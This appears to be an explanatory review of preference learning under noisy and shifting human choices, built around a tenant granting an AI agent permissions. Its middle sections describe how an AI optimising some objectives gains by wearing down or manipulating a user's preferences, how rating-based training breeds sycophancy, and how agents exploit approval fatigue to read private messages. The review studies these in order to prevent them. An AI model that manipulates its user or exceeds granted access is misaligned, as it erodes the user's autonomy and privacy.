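Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces error if the answers are independent. If a tenant answers three times with a 10% chance of error each time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (2.7% for exactly two wrong answers, plus 0.1% for three). But a tenant who remembers the first answer and repeats it twice is still wrong 10% of the time. Repetition also helps little when the preference is weak. A tenant who picks the formal letter 60% of the time will pick the friendly one at least twice in three tries about 35% of the time, though little is lost if the agent then writes the friendly letter.

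Asking three times also triples the cost. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the training loss instead. Let *L*(A) be the ordinary loss when the record shows that the tenant chose A, and *L*(B) the loss when it shows B. If the tenant truly prefers A, the record shows A with probability 1 − *e* and B with probability *e*. We want a corrected loss, *C*, that averages out to the loss we would have had without mistakes:

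(1 − *e*) × *C*(A) + *e* × *C*(B) = *L*(A)

(1 − *e*) × *C*(B) + *e* × *C*(A) = *L*(B)

Solving the two equations gives

*C*(A) = [(1 − *e*) × *L*(A) − *e* × *L*(B)] / (1 − 2*e*)

With 10% error, this is 1.125 × *L*(A) − 0.125 × *L*(B). The recorded choice gets a weight slightly above one, and the opposite choice gets a small negative weight. At 50% error, the formula divides by zero because the answers contain no information.

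The correction removes the bias but needs more data. If a share *p* of true choices favour A, the recorded share is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. Mistakes therefore shrink every real difference by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, while the random scatter in a sample stays about the same. Because scatter falls with the square root of the sample size, the data requirement grows by roughly

1 / (1 − 2*e*)²

which is 1.6 times at 10% error and 2.8 times at 20%. A company would usually do better to ask about many different pairs of letters and correct the loss than to ask about every pair three times. It would still have to repeat some pairs to estimate *e*.

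Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews. They reversed 40% of the choices in the training data and measured how positive the trained model's reviews were, on a scale up to 1. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO scored with no reversed choices. The advantage was smaller with real conversations and an assumed error rate of 10%. There, the corrected method improved the win rate of Meta's language model Llama 2 by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

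The correction assumes that developers know the error rate and that it is the same for every pair, but neither is likely. In the kidney studies, people almost never changed their answers on easy pairs but often did on hard ones. The film experiment avoided this problem because the researchers removed pairs with similar scores before reversing choices at random.

Assuming too high an error rate can make a weak preference look stronger than it is. The nearly indifferent tenant made no mistakes and picked the formal letter 60% of the time. A developer who assumes a 20% error rate would calculate a true share of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 67%, and the fitted gap would grow from 0.41 to 0.69. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for close calls, so counting all retest disagreement as error corrects for them twice.

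Newer methods relax these assumptions. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversed answer depend on the question and the two responses. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows different error rates in the two directions and doesn't require developers to know either rate. This flexibility makes it harder to tell an unreliable answer from an unusual preference. Repeating a few hundred questions would probably help more than a more sophisticated loss function, because it directly measures the reliability that these methods have to estimate.

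Random error of the usual size is manageable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, most real annotation has an error rate of 5% to 20%. The retests of preferences about candidates, money and imaginary lives imply rates of 13% to 16%, which fall in this range. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated choices. Rewards still followed the same upward trend as the number of comparisons grew, though the researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out.

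Response times could help to separate weak preferences from strong ones. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds them to the Bradley-Terry model, assuming that close choices take longer. The kidney participants were indeed slower when they departed from their usual answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares times only within groups of similar answers, because the link between speed and preference strength varies across people and settings. Both methods could mistake the inattentive tenant's quick, random taps for strong preferences.

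### When old answers go out of date

Suppose tenants make no mistakes, but each has a 2% chance every month of switching between yes and no. If a share *q* currently disagree with their original answer, the share next month will be 0.98*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*). Starting from zero, the share after *n* months is

(1 − 0.96ⁿ) / 2

which is 19% after a year. Adding up twelve lots of 2% would give 24%, but some tenants switch back. After two years the share is 31%, and it approaches 50%, when the original answer is no better than a coin toss. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for delegation preferences.

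More answers from the same month wouldn't help much. If each answer had a 10% chance of misstating the person's preference at the time, the majority of three answers from a year ago would be wrong about today's preference 21% of the time, compared with 10% for a single answer from today.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) lets the Bradley-Terry scores change over time and gives recent choices more weight. It multiplies the loss for each choice by γ raised to the power of the choice's age in time steps, where γ is below 1. With γ at 0.95, a choice 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new one.

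This weighting also limits how much a model can learn from a long record. If one choice arrives at each step, the weighted record is never more informative than (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) equally weighted choices, however long it gets. The limit is 39 choices when γ is 0.95 and fewer than 6 when it is 0.7. A developer who lowers γ so that the model follows changes faster will also make it follow more random mistakes.

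Son and colleagues tested the method only on simulated change. In one test, they gradually shifted survey answers on global issues from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion over 100 steps. A model trained with the weighting predicted over 60% of the final preferences, compared with about 55% for standard methods. In other tests, they switched suddenly from one automatic judge to another. The method's advantage reached 20% when the switch was recent and reversed most of the choices, but largely disappeared when the switch was less drastic. Ordinary changes of mind may therefore be too small for the method to make much difference.

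The method assumes that every choice has a date, that data exist for every period and that the newest answers are the best guide. The last assumption fails for a tenant who bans the agent in April after a quarrel and allows it again in May. It also fails if the company rewrites its question in April, because giving newer answers more weight also gives more weight to any bias in the new wording.

People's preferences change at different times. *PEARL* (2026) tries to forget old preferences only for users whose preferences have changed. In one simulation, 75% of users changed over three rounds and then settled, and the method finished 3.6 points ahead of a simpler one. The researchers did not simulate continuous change because they considered it unrealistic and expect preferences to settle after a transition. That expectation seems doubtful for preferences about AI agents, whose abilities keep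 changing.

Even a good method takes time to detect a change. In *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of reviews, the estimates lagged behind a simulated shift because feedback arrived only after each interaction. Real behaviour is also harder to interpret than simulated behaviour. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 lasting interests in records of what people did online. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded. A sudden burst of interest could be a brief need or the start of a lasting one. These figures describe what people looked at, which depends partly on what a website showed them, so they don't show how long a permission lasts.

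### People who are still finding out

A tenant who has just started using an agent may change their answers because they are still learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help such a person, using an imagined row of slot machines with unknown odds. In each round, the person asks for a machine and the robot decides which to play. The person sees whether it pays out, but the robot sees only the requests.

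If the person already knows the best machine and makes only occasional slips, the robot can play the one they request most. But Chan and colleagues proved that if the person is still learning and always asks for the machine that has paid best so far, this rule can leave the two permanently stuck on a worse one. The same could happen to the tenant who gives up on an agent after one bad message, if the agent treats the refusal as a settled preference and never offers again.

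In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, a robot with an accurate model of how the person learned improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies. A robot designed as if the person already knew what they wanted made results worse in four out of five cases. Some poor learners were surprisingly easy to help. People who repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss do badly alone, but the robot could infer from each request whether the last round had paid out. With its help, they did almost as well as the best strategy.

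The method assumes that the robot has a correct model of how the person learns. A wrong model could make things worse, and one type of learner benefited only when the model was exactly right. Every "person" in the study was a computer program, so the results show that treating learning as noise is a mistake, but they don't show how a real tenant learns.

*Beyond expert users* (2026) goes further by simulating users who have preferences only about features they have already formed a view on. The agent has to help them form others. An agent trained on simulated users who can answer everything does best by asking many questions at the start. But a new tenant, for example, can't usefully say how formal a rent complaint should be, though they could react to two drafts.

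What an agent shows people also affects what they learn about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), an economic model, finds that people learn most about their tastes by trying products one at a time, and that bundles can hide or even strengthen a mistaken belief. If an agent always drafts and sends a letter in one step, a tenant who dislikes the result may not know whether the drafting or the sending caused the problem. A company that profits from sending could have a reason to keep the two steps combined.

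### More of the same question

Suppose 52% of tenants would let an agent write to their landlord if a company asked plainly, but 60% say yes below a picture of a delighted user. After 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70% and includes the true figure. After 10,000, it runs from 59% to 61% and doesn't. The expected squared error is

bias² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

where *p* is the share who say yes to the slanted question and *n* is the number of answers. More data shrink only the second term. Noise correction doesn't remove the bias, because it assumes that mistakes are unrelated to the picture, and recent answers are no better if they come from the same page.

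The setting in which people answer can also mislead a model, even when every answer is sincere. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the data omits something that affects people's choices (hidden context), standard Bradley-Terry training ranks options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others, regardless of how much people care.

Suppose a tenant wants an AI agent to send six letters in ten at once, which saves a minute each, and to check first on the other four, which avoids an hour of trouble each. A model that can't tell the two kinds of letter apart will learn that the tenant prefers immediate sending, because that is the preference for most letters. If the agent then sends all ten at once, it saves six minutes but causes four hours of trouble.

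To detect such effects, developers can randomly vary the wording, order and starting numbers, and record which version each person saw. They can also mix types of question. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared the same paintings in pairs. The experts agreed more on the rankings from pairs, but the pairs gave no common scale for comparing different categories of painting. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a method that switches between ratings and comparisons as it learns. Its simulations assume that a comparison costs two or three times as much as a rating.

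Mixing formats corrects for bias only if the formats' biases roughly cancel out, and they may not. A developer can tell from the variation that the format matters, but not which format is right. In the gift card experiment, the midpoint between the highest and lowest shares who chose anonymity is 31%, but there is no reason to think this is the true figure.

Some researchers try to change how people choose instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training and question wording could make people's choices fit the learning method's assumptions. Training increased the fit, but wording had a clear effect only in some settings. Choices that fit are easier to learn from, but if a company trained tenants to judge letters in the way that suited its software, the more predictable data wouldn't prove that the company understood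 the tenants any better.

### Past choices or written instructions?

Developers can also skip training a new model and give an agent either a person's past choices or instructions the person has written. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two. Their 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could see their earlier choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on how well the AI chose. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves.

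Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted people's new choices 74% of the time when given each person's 13 earlier choices, 71% when given their written instructions, and 65% when given no information about them. With only two well-selected choices, it was as accurate as with the instructions.

The instructions seem to have been worse because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions from the same 13 choices, the match rate rose to 73%. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the ones people wrote.

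Choices were the better guide for 46% of people, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were poor judges of which would work better for them. Among those for whom one method did work better, 56% picked it, which was not significantly more than half.

The comparison somewhat favours past choices, because the researchers judged both methods by how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. If the format influenced people's choices, it probably influenced the past choices and the predicted ones in similar ways, and Claude could have learned that influence along with the preference. The experiment also took less than half an hour on average, so it doesn't show which method would work better a year later. Claude matched 69% of choices between the hard pairs when it had past choices, but nobody chose between the same pair twice, so we can't tell how much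 of the remaining 31% was predictable.

Preferences about gambles are also easier to learn from examples than permissions are. A tenant can simply write "never mention my health to the landlord", whereas an agent that relied on past choices might see no relevant example until it was too late. Giving the agent both written instructions and past choices doesn't settle what it should do when they conflict. When they did, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only 49%, so a tenant who gave both models the same information could get different behaviour.

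### Asking when unsure

An agent can also ask the tenant again whenever its prediction is uncertain. Suppose it knows that the tenant wanted it to write to the landlord last month, there is a 2% chance that the tenant has changed their mind since then, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The tenant now answers no. The probability that the tenant changed their mind and answered correctly is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, while the probability that they did not change their mind and answered wrongly is 0.98 × 0.1, or 9.8%. The chance that the tenant has changed their mind is therefore 1.8 / 11.6, or about 16%. If the tenant says no again, and the second answer is independent of the first, the chance rises to about 62%.

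The agent should still not write the letter after the first no, because sending a letter wrongly usually does more harm than delaying it. But it would be too early to delete everything the agent has learned about the tenant's wishes.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) gives more direct evidence about where to ask. It describes a system that predicts which data users will let an agent access. Users became significantly less willing to grant access after the agent made a mistake, so an error is a good time to check old permissions. The researchers also expect difficulty with new users, people whose circumstances have changed, and some situations that are hard to predict.

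This remedy assumes that an agent can detect when it is unsure and will then ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models on 156 scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out the task with tools than when only judging a proposed action. Putting the question in equivalent ways changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points, so models' decisions depend on context too.

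High agreement with people's judgements did not guarantee good behaviour. A simple keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the test, matched the human judges' decisions more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. When the instructions stated the rules explicitly, the models followed them almost perfectly. A tenant who wants to see every letter first should probably say so explicitly instead of relying on the agent to detect when it is uncertain.

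### What pooling can and cannot fix

Pooled answers can be reliable even when individual answers aren't, because unrelated mistakes by different people tend to cancel out. Suppose 70% of tenants want to check letters before an AI agent sends them, and 1,000 tenants answer once, each with a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. On average, 66% will say yes (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7), with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A company that knows the error rate can correct the estimate to 70% ((0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8), with a standard error of 1.9 points. That is accurate enough to choose a default, even though about one in ten stored answers is wrong.

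The calculation depends on having many people, not just many answers. If *N* answers come from people who each give *m*, and answers from the same person correlate at *r*, they are worth about as much as

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. Ten people who give 100 answers each, with a correlation of 0.1, provide the equivalent of only 92. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar problem in real ratings. In one dataset, taking account of each rater's habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100.

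Mistakes also have to be unrelated to what people are judging. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* analysed ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI were. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. They conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise.

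The gap could partly be random error. A careless rating of a request that deserves 95 has far more room to be too low than too high, so random answers would lower the scores of very harmful requests. Either way, more ratings from the same people wouldn't remove the bias. Dropping inconsistent raters may also be the wrong solution, since some of them may sincerely hold more permissive views, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

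## Which preferences should an AI serve when they change?

In March, a tenant lets an AI agent read their messages so that it can deal with the landlord. In April, the agent quotes from a private conversation with a friend, and the tenant says they regret giving permission but doesn't revoke it. By June, the tenant has grown used to the agent and no longer minds. If all three views are sincere, more data and better noise correction can't determine whether the agent should have kept reading in April, because someone has to decide which view counts.

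No study has followed people through such a sequence, so the case for each answer rests mostly on philosophy and mathematical models. The closest experiments provide only indirect evidence, because they measured political opinions, attitudes to chatbots, and approvals in a simulation where nobody's real messages were at risk.

### March, April or June

The simplest rule is to serve whatever the tenant wants when the agent acts, so the agent would read in March, stop in April and start again in June. The tenant has to live with the result now, and few people would want a machine to overrule them because of something they said months ago. But an agent that serves current wishes can also succeed by changing them. A tenant who has stopped caring about privacy is easy to satisfy, and the agent's reading may have caused them to stop caring.

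An agent could keep to an earlier view instead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. People make such rules because they expect their resolve to weaken, so an assistant that gives way immediately is no help. But the tenant's permission in March was a guess about something they had never tried, not a promise to themselves. The agent would be holding them to that guess after they had learned more. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models assistants that rely on people's past preferences. In its model, heavier reliance on the past left the population worse off, though faster updating might offset some of the harm.

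The later view is better informed, since by June the tenant knows what it is like to have an agent read their messages. But the tenant holds that view only because the agent kept reading. If it had stopped in April, the tenant might have been just as content in June. The tenant could therefore approve of either choice in hindsight, so their later approval can't help the agent choose.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Suppose a week of reading is worth +1 by the tenant's March view, −3 by the April view and +1 by the June view. With equal weights, the average is −0.33, so the agent should stop. With 60% on June and 20% on each of the other months, the average is +0.2, so the agent should carry on. The tenant's answers don't determine which weights to use.

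The agent also can't be sure that the April regret reflects a real change. *PersonaMem-v3* treats isolated contradictions in a person's history as noise and repeated ones as a possible shift. That is sensible for tastes in music, but it would lead an agent to ignore the tenant's one complaint. The tenant may also have felt uneasy for weeks before complaining. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models notice changed preferences, separates when a preference changes from when the person mentions it. Like a single no to the landlord question, one expression of regret is a good reason to pause but not proof of a lasting change.

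### What the tenant would want on reflection

Another candidate is the preference the tenant would hold if fully informed. This explains why some changes of mind deserve more weight than others. If the tenant regretted the permission only because they wrongly believed that the agent forwards every message to its maker, they would stop regretting it once they learned the truth. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues similarly distinguished changes due to practice from changes due to fatigue.

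But information doesn't always settle which preference to serve. The tenant may know the same facts in April and June and care less about privacy in June. Nobody can observe what a fully informed tenant would want, either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy is impartial, calm and, in one version, omniscient, which no real person can be. The agent or its maker would have to guess, and a company that profits from access to messages has a reason to guess that an informed tenant would allow it.

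The agent could also ask how the tenant wants their own preferences to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of one author who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and who would welcome a recommender system that brought this about. Someone with a guilty pleasure may not want a system to strengthen it. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use the term "preference-change preferences", which Ashton and Franklin explain as people's views about what may alter their preferences.

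In March, the agent could therefore ask, "If you get used to this, should I take that as agreement?" A tenant who hopes to become more relaxed about technology might say yes, while one who fears becoming careless might say no. A no would give the agent a reason, independent of its own judgement, to discount the tenant's view in June.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could try to shift these higher-level preferences too, and so give itself permission to shift the rest. They also say that higher-level preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI. The end-of-life studies found little sign that general goals outlast specific wishes, so it would be risky to assume that preferences about preferences outlast ordinary ones.

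### A model in which the AI can change its user

Carroll and colleagues modelled the problem mathematically. In a standard model of decision-making, an AI observes the state of the world and takes an action, which leads to a new state. A reward function that never changes scores each step, and the AI tries to maximise the total.

Their model adds the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including preferences, beliefs and mood. An action can now change both the world and θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so the total becomes

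total = sum over all steps of *R*θ(state, action, next state)

and someone has to choose which θ goes into the formula at each step.

The tenant's case shows how much depends on this choice. In April, a week of the agent's reading is worth −3 to the tenant, and a week without it is worth 0. The example assumes that the tenant gets used to the reading after one more week, and that each week of reading is then worth +1. If the agent stops, the tenant continues to mind. The table covers ten weeks and applies each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

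| Objective | Which view judges each week | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The tenant's view that week | Keeps reading | Can reward changing the tenant |
| Final | The view at the end | Keeps reading | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The view at the start | Stops | Can lock in an old view |
| Natural shifts | The views the tenant would have had without the AI | Stops | Gives up on helping views improve |
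| Constrained real-time | That week's view, but the AI may not alter how views develop | Stops | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | That week's view, with no regard for later weeks | Stops | Overlooks long-term harm |
| Privileged | One view that developers consider correct | Depends on the view | Developers must choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every view the tenant could reach, each of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Stops | May allow only inaction |

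The real-time objective rewards the agent for wearing the tenant down. Reading loses 3 points in the first week and gains 1 in each later week, so the total becomes positive in the fifth week and reaches +6 after ten. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases with two views and a one-way change between them. If the change raises the person's long-run average reward above any level possible without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause it. They consider recommender systems that maximise clicks over time a real example of this objective.

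Under the final objective, changing the tenant's preferences raises the AI's score from the first week, because the tenant will judge that week after getting used to the reading. Standard training on people's ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after the model has had a chance to impress them. The sycophancy of models trained on ratings is consistent with this.

An AI that serves a person's initial view can still have a reason to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into the life of a poet and keeps him there after he has come to hate it. The result also depends on which moment counts as initial. If it is March, when the tenant gave permission, the same objective requires the agent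 to keep reading through April. Retraining the agent in June might not help, because the agent's reading would by then have produced the tenant's answer.

Under five of the eight objectives, the agent should stop. Now suppose the agent is reminding the tenant to do exercises for a bad back. The tenant hates the first week and is glad of every week after that, so the numbers are the same as before. Most people would want this agent to persist, yet under the same five objectives it should still stop. No formula that uses only these numbers can therefore get both cases right. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that a different story with the same mathematical structure can reverse our view of whether an influence is good.

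They conclude that developers face a trade-off between building AI systems that are too cautious to be much use and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. In their model, the AI knows all of a person's possible views and how each action changes them, so real systems have a harder task. Several of the objectives also depend on a clear definition of inaction. For a standing permission, it isn't obvious whether inaction means the agent stops reading or carries on as before.

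The result is a convincing argument against relying on one formula, but it applies less to agents that can ask people about their preferences. The model doesn't explicitly include the tenant's views about how their preferences should change, a limitation that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Those views could distinguish the messages from the exercises, because the tenant may want to become someone who exercises but not someone who doesn't care who reads their messages.

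### Standards for a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong basic target. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, and they can change through learning, reflection, drift or deliberate effort. They can also adapt to bad circumstances, as when people stop wanting what they can't have. When a person's values really change, the new preferences needn't be any better informed than the old ones, so an AI can't decide which to follow from the preferences alone.

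They propose that an AI should meet the standards suited to its role. A system with a narrow task should do it well by the relevant criteria. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which means being open about its uncertainty, helping people make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, letting their values develop without manipulating them, and respecting other people.

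An agent that met these standards would have treated the April regret as a reason to talk to the tenant, whatever the tenant came to think in June. It would also have considered the friend, who never agreed to let an AI read the conversation. None of the eight objectives accounts for the friend, because each is based only on the tenant's point of view.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already do something like this. When people compare chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, they judge the answers against a standard rather than say what they want for themselves. On this view, a model learns the standard from their choices.

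But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide the standards collectively. Any survey or panel that helps will face the familiar problems of random error, leading questions and changing views. Two people can also agree that a good assistant respects privacy and still disagree about whether it should have stopped reading in April.

Standards still have two advantages over individual preferences. Many people can contribute to them, which reduces random error, and people can debate them before an agent can influence a particular user. They work best as limits on what an agent may do to obtain or keep a permission. The tenant still has to say whether they want the agent to read their messages.

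### How much do AI systems change people?

These arguments matter more if AI systems change what people want. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

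Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The covert version had few opportunities to discuss the policy. The subject came up in about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the site. When the policy came up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

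Timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions immediately afterwards. In a separate test on the same site, a chatbot that praised social media shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later. If the 21-point shift faded at a similar rate, well over a third of it would be gone within three weeks, and a company that recorded people's answers on the day would mistake that part for a lasting change.

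The small effect of the covert hints is only partly reassuring about permissions for agents. The chatbot had to wait for someone to mention money or work, but an agent can ask for access to messages at any time. Its request may be closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of hints. Velez and colleagues also chose a policy on which few people have firm views, and the same is probably true of permissions.

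Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied a case closer to that of the tenant growing used to the agent. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The chatbot had no memory of earlier days for one group, received summaries of the earlier conversations for another, and received a profile based on a long questionnaire for a third.

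Most of the changes occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and said they were more likely to follow its advice. By the end, they were also more willing to agree that sharing intimate information with an AI is acceptable. This was the largest of the four changes in norms the researchers measured, ahead of those for seeking friendship, care or advice from a chatbot.

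Personalisation had smaller and less consistent effects:

- **Disclosure.** People in all groups described their conversations as increasingly intimate, with no difference between groups. But when the researchers counted pieces of personal information in the messages, the number rose by about 1.0 from the first day to the fifth with the chatbot that remembered, compared with about 0.6 with the one that didn't.
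- **Reliance.** In a final task, people judged the AI's ideas for new uses of a household object. Neither form of personalisation made them accept more impossible ideas. Those whose chatbot remembered them accepted about half an idea more of the plausible kind.
- **Regret.** The groups didn't differ reliably in how much they regretted what they had shared.

The results for counted disclosures and plausible ideas come from exploratory analyses, so they need repeating. Every group talked to an AI, so the study can't show how much of the general shift came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions twice. Because the researchers asked about regret only at the end, they would have missed anyone who regretted sharing on the second day but had stopped minding by the fifth.

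Still, the change in norms is a problem for anyone basing an agent's standards on a survey of its users. If five short conversations can make intimate disclosure seem more acceptable, regular users will probably set looser standards than people who have never tried an agent. Regular users know more about agents, but agents have also had more time to influence them, so a fair survey would need to include both groups.

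### Letting permissions run out

An expiry date is the most direct protection against an outdated permission. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for withdrawing it as circumstances change or letting it lapse with age. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke a permission, though most of the five commercial agents it examined offered continuous control.

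*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the shortest possible expiry, in which the agent loses its access and scheduled jobs as soon as it completes the task. The tenant's agent could read messages only until the landlord agreed to a repair. This suits a single repair but would be tiresome for someone who writes to the landlord every week.

How often should a longer permission expire? Suppose a tenant has given 20 permissions, and use the same illustrative rates as before: a 2% chance each month that the tenant changes their mind and a 10% chance of a wrong answer.

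| Renewal | Requests per year | Stored answers that are wrong just before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 240 | 12% |
| Every three months | 80 | 15% |
| Every year | 20 | 25% |

Monthly renewal requires 160 more requests a year than quarterly renewal and barely improves the answers, because most of the remaining mistakes are random errors that a new answer is just as likely to contain. Quarterly renewal looks like a reasonable compromise here, but a company would need to retest its own users to find the real rates.

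A permission to read messages should lapse if the tenant doesn't respond. Letting a permission lapse isn't always safe, since the tenant could lose their home if an agent stops paying the rent. Withdrawing a permission can also fail for technical reasons. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when one agent has passed work to others, a user's change of mind may not reach all of them.

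### Renewals that people read

The calculation assumes that people think about each request, and many don't. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* compares constant requests to cookie banners, which taught people to click without reading. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Thirteen chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but the answers show how an agent could get permanent permission from someone who just wanted to get back to work.

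Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 more, and reached a similar conclusion. They advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may be approving out of fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If the tenant refuses to let the agent open one conversation, the agent should find out whether the refusal applies to that conversation or to all private messages.

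One possible way to handle changing preferences is to have people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another decided only the cases that an AI reviewer passed on to them, and the third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

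The people who set rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, so they put off most decisions. They then received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent on the rules. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was also about 20 percentage points lower than for people who judged every action.

One of those actions was reading private messages. Among people who judged every action, 35% allowed it, compared with 74% of those who had chosen "ask" for private information. But the second group leaves out the ten people who had chosen "never", who were presumably the most cautious. Of all 35 people who set rules, including two who had chosen "allow", the agent read the messages for 19, or 54%. This gap is smaller but still worrying. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel protected, so they examined each request less closely. However,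 the groups are small, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment.

A renewal request should therefore tell the tenant how the agent has used its access. "The agent read 212 messages last month, including 40 from friends, and used three of them" is more informative than "Continue to allow access?" It also takes longer to read, which is another reason to send it quarterly rather than daily.

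### Where to be strict

An agent can ask for permission less often if it begins with actions that people can undo. It could draft a letter before it gets permission to send one, or read only the landlord's messages before it reads everyone's. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show clearly which actions are reversible. The tenant can then save their attention for the requests that matter most, and learn about the agent from mistakes that are easy to fix.

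Reading messages is hard to classify, though, because the agent can delete its copies but can't take back what it has already told the landlord. Small steps can also change preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on how preferences change, reports that making a choice is most likely to alter a person's preferences when those preferences are already weak or uncertain. A tenant who agrees to one harmless extension after another may end up granting access they would have refused if asked for it all at once. Before a major extension, the agent should therefore show the tenant all the access it would then have, not just the latest addition.

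Developers could also have an agent ask for permission more often where a person's answers vary, since stored answers are least reliable there. If a tenant always allows the agent to check the calendar but keeps changing their mind about private messages, the agent should ask more often about the messages. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) describes a system that learns from a person's past decisions about sharing data, and suggests that the system return contradictory cases to the user and occasionally ask about routine ones to detect a change.

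This approach can fail when people approve requests out of habit. A tenant who clicks "allow" without reading always gives the same answer, so the system will check that permission least. Developers can avoid this by occasionally asking questions outside the task and measuring how much the answers vary, instead of counting clicks.

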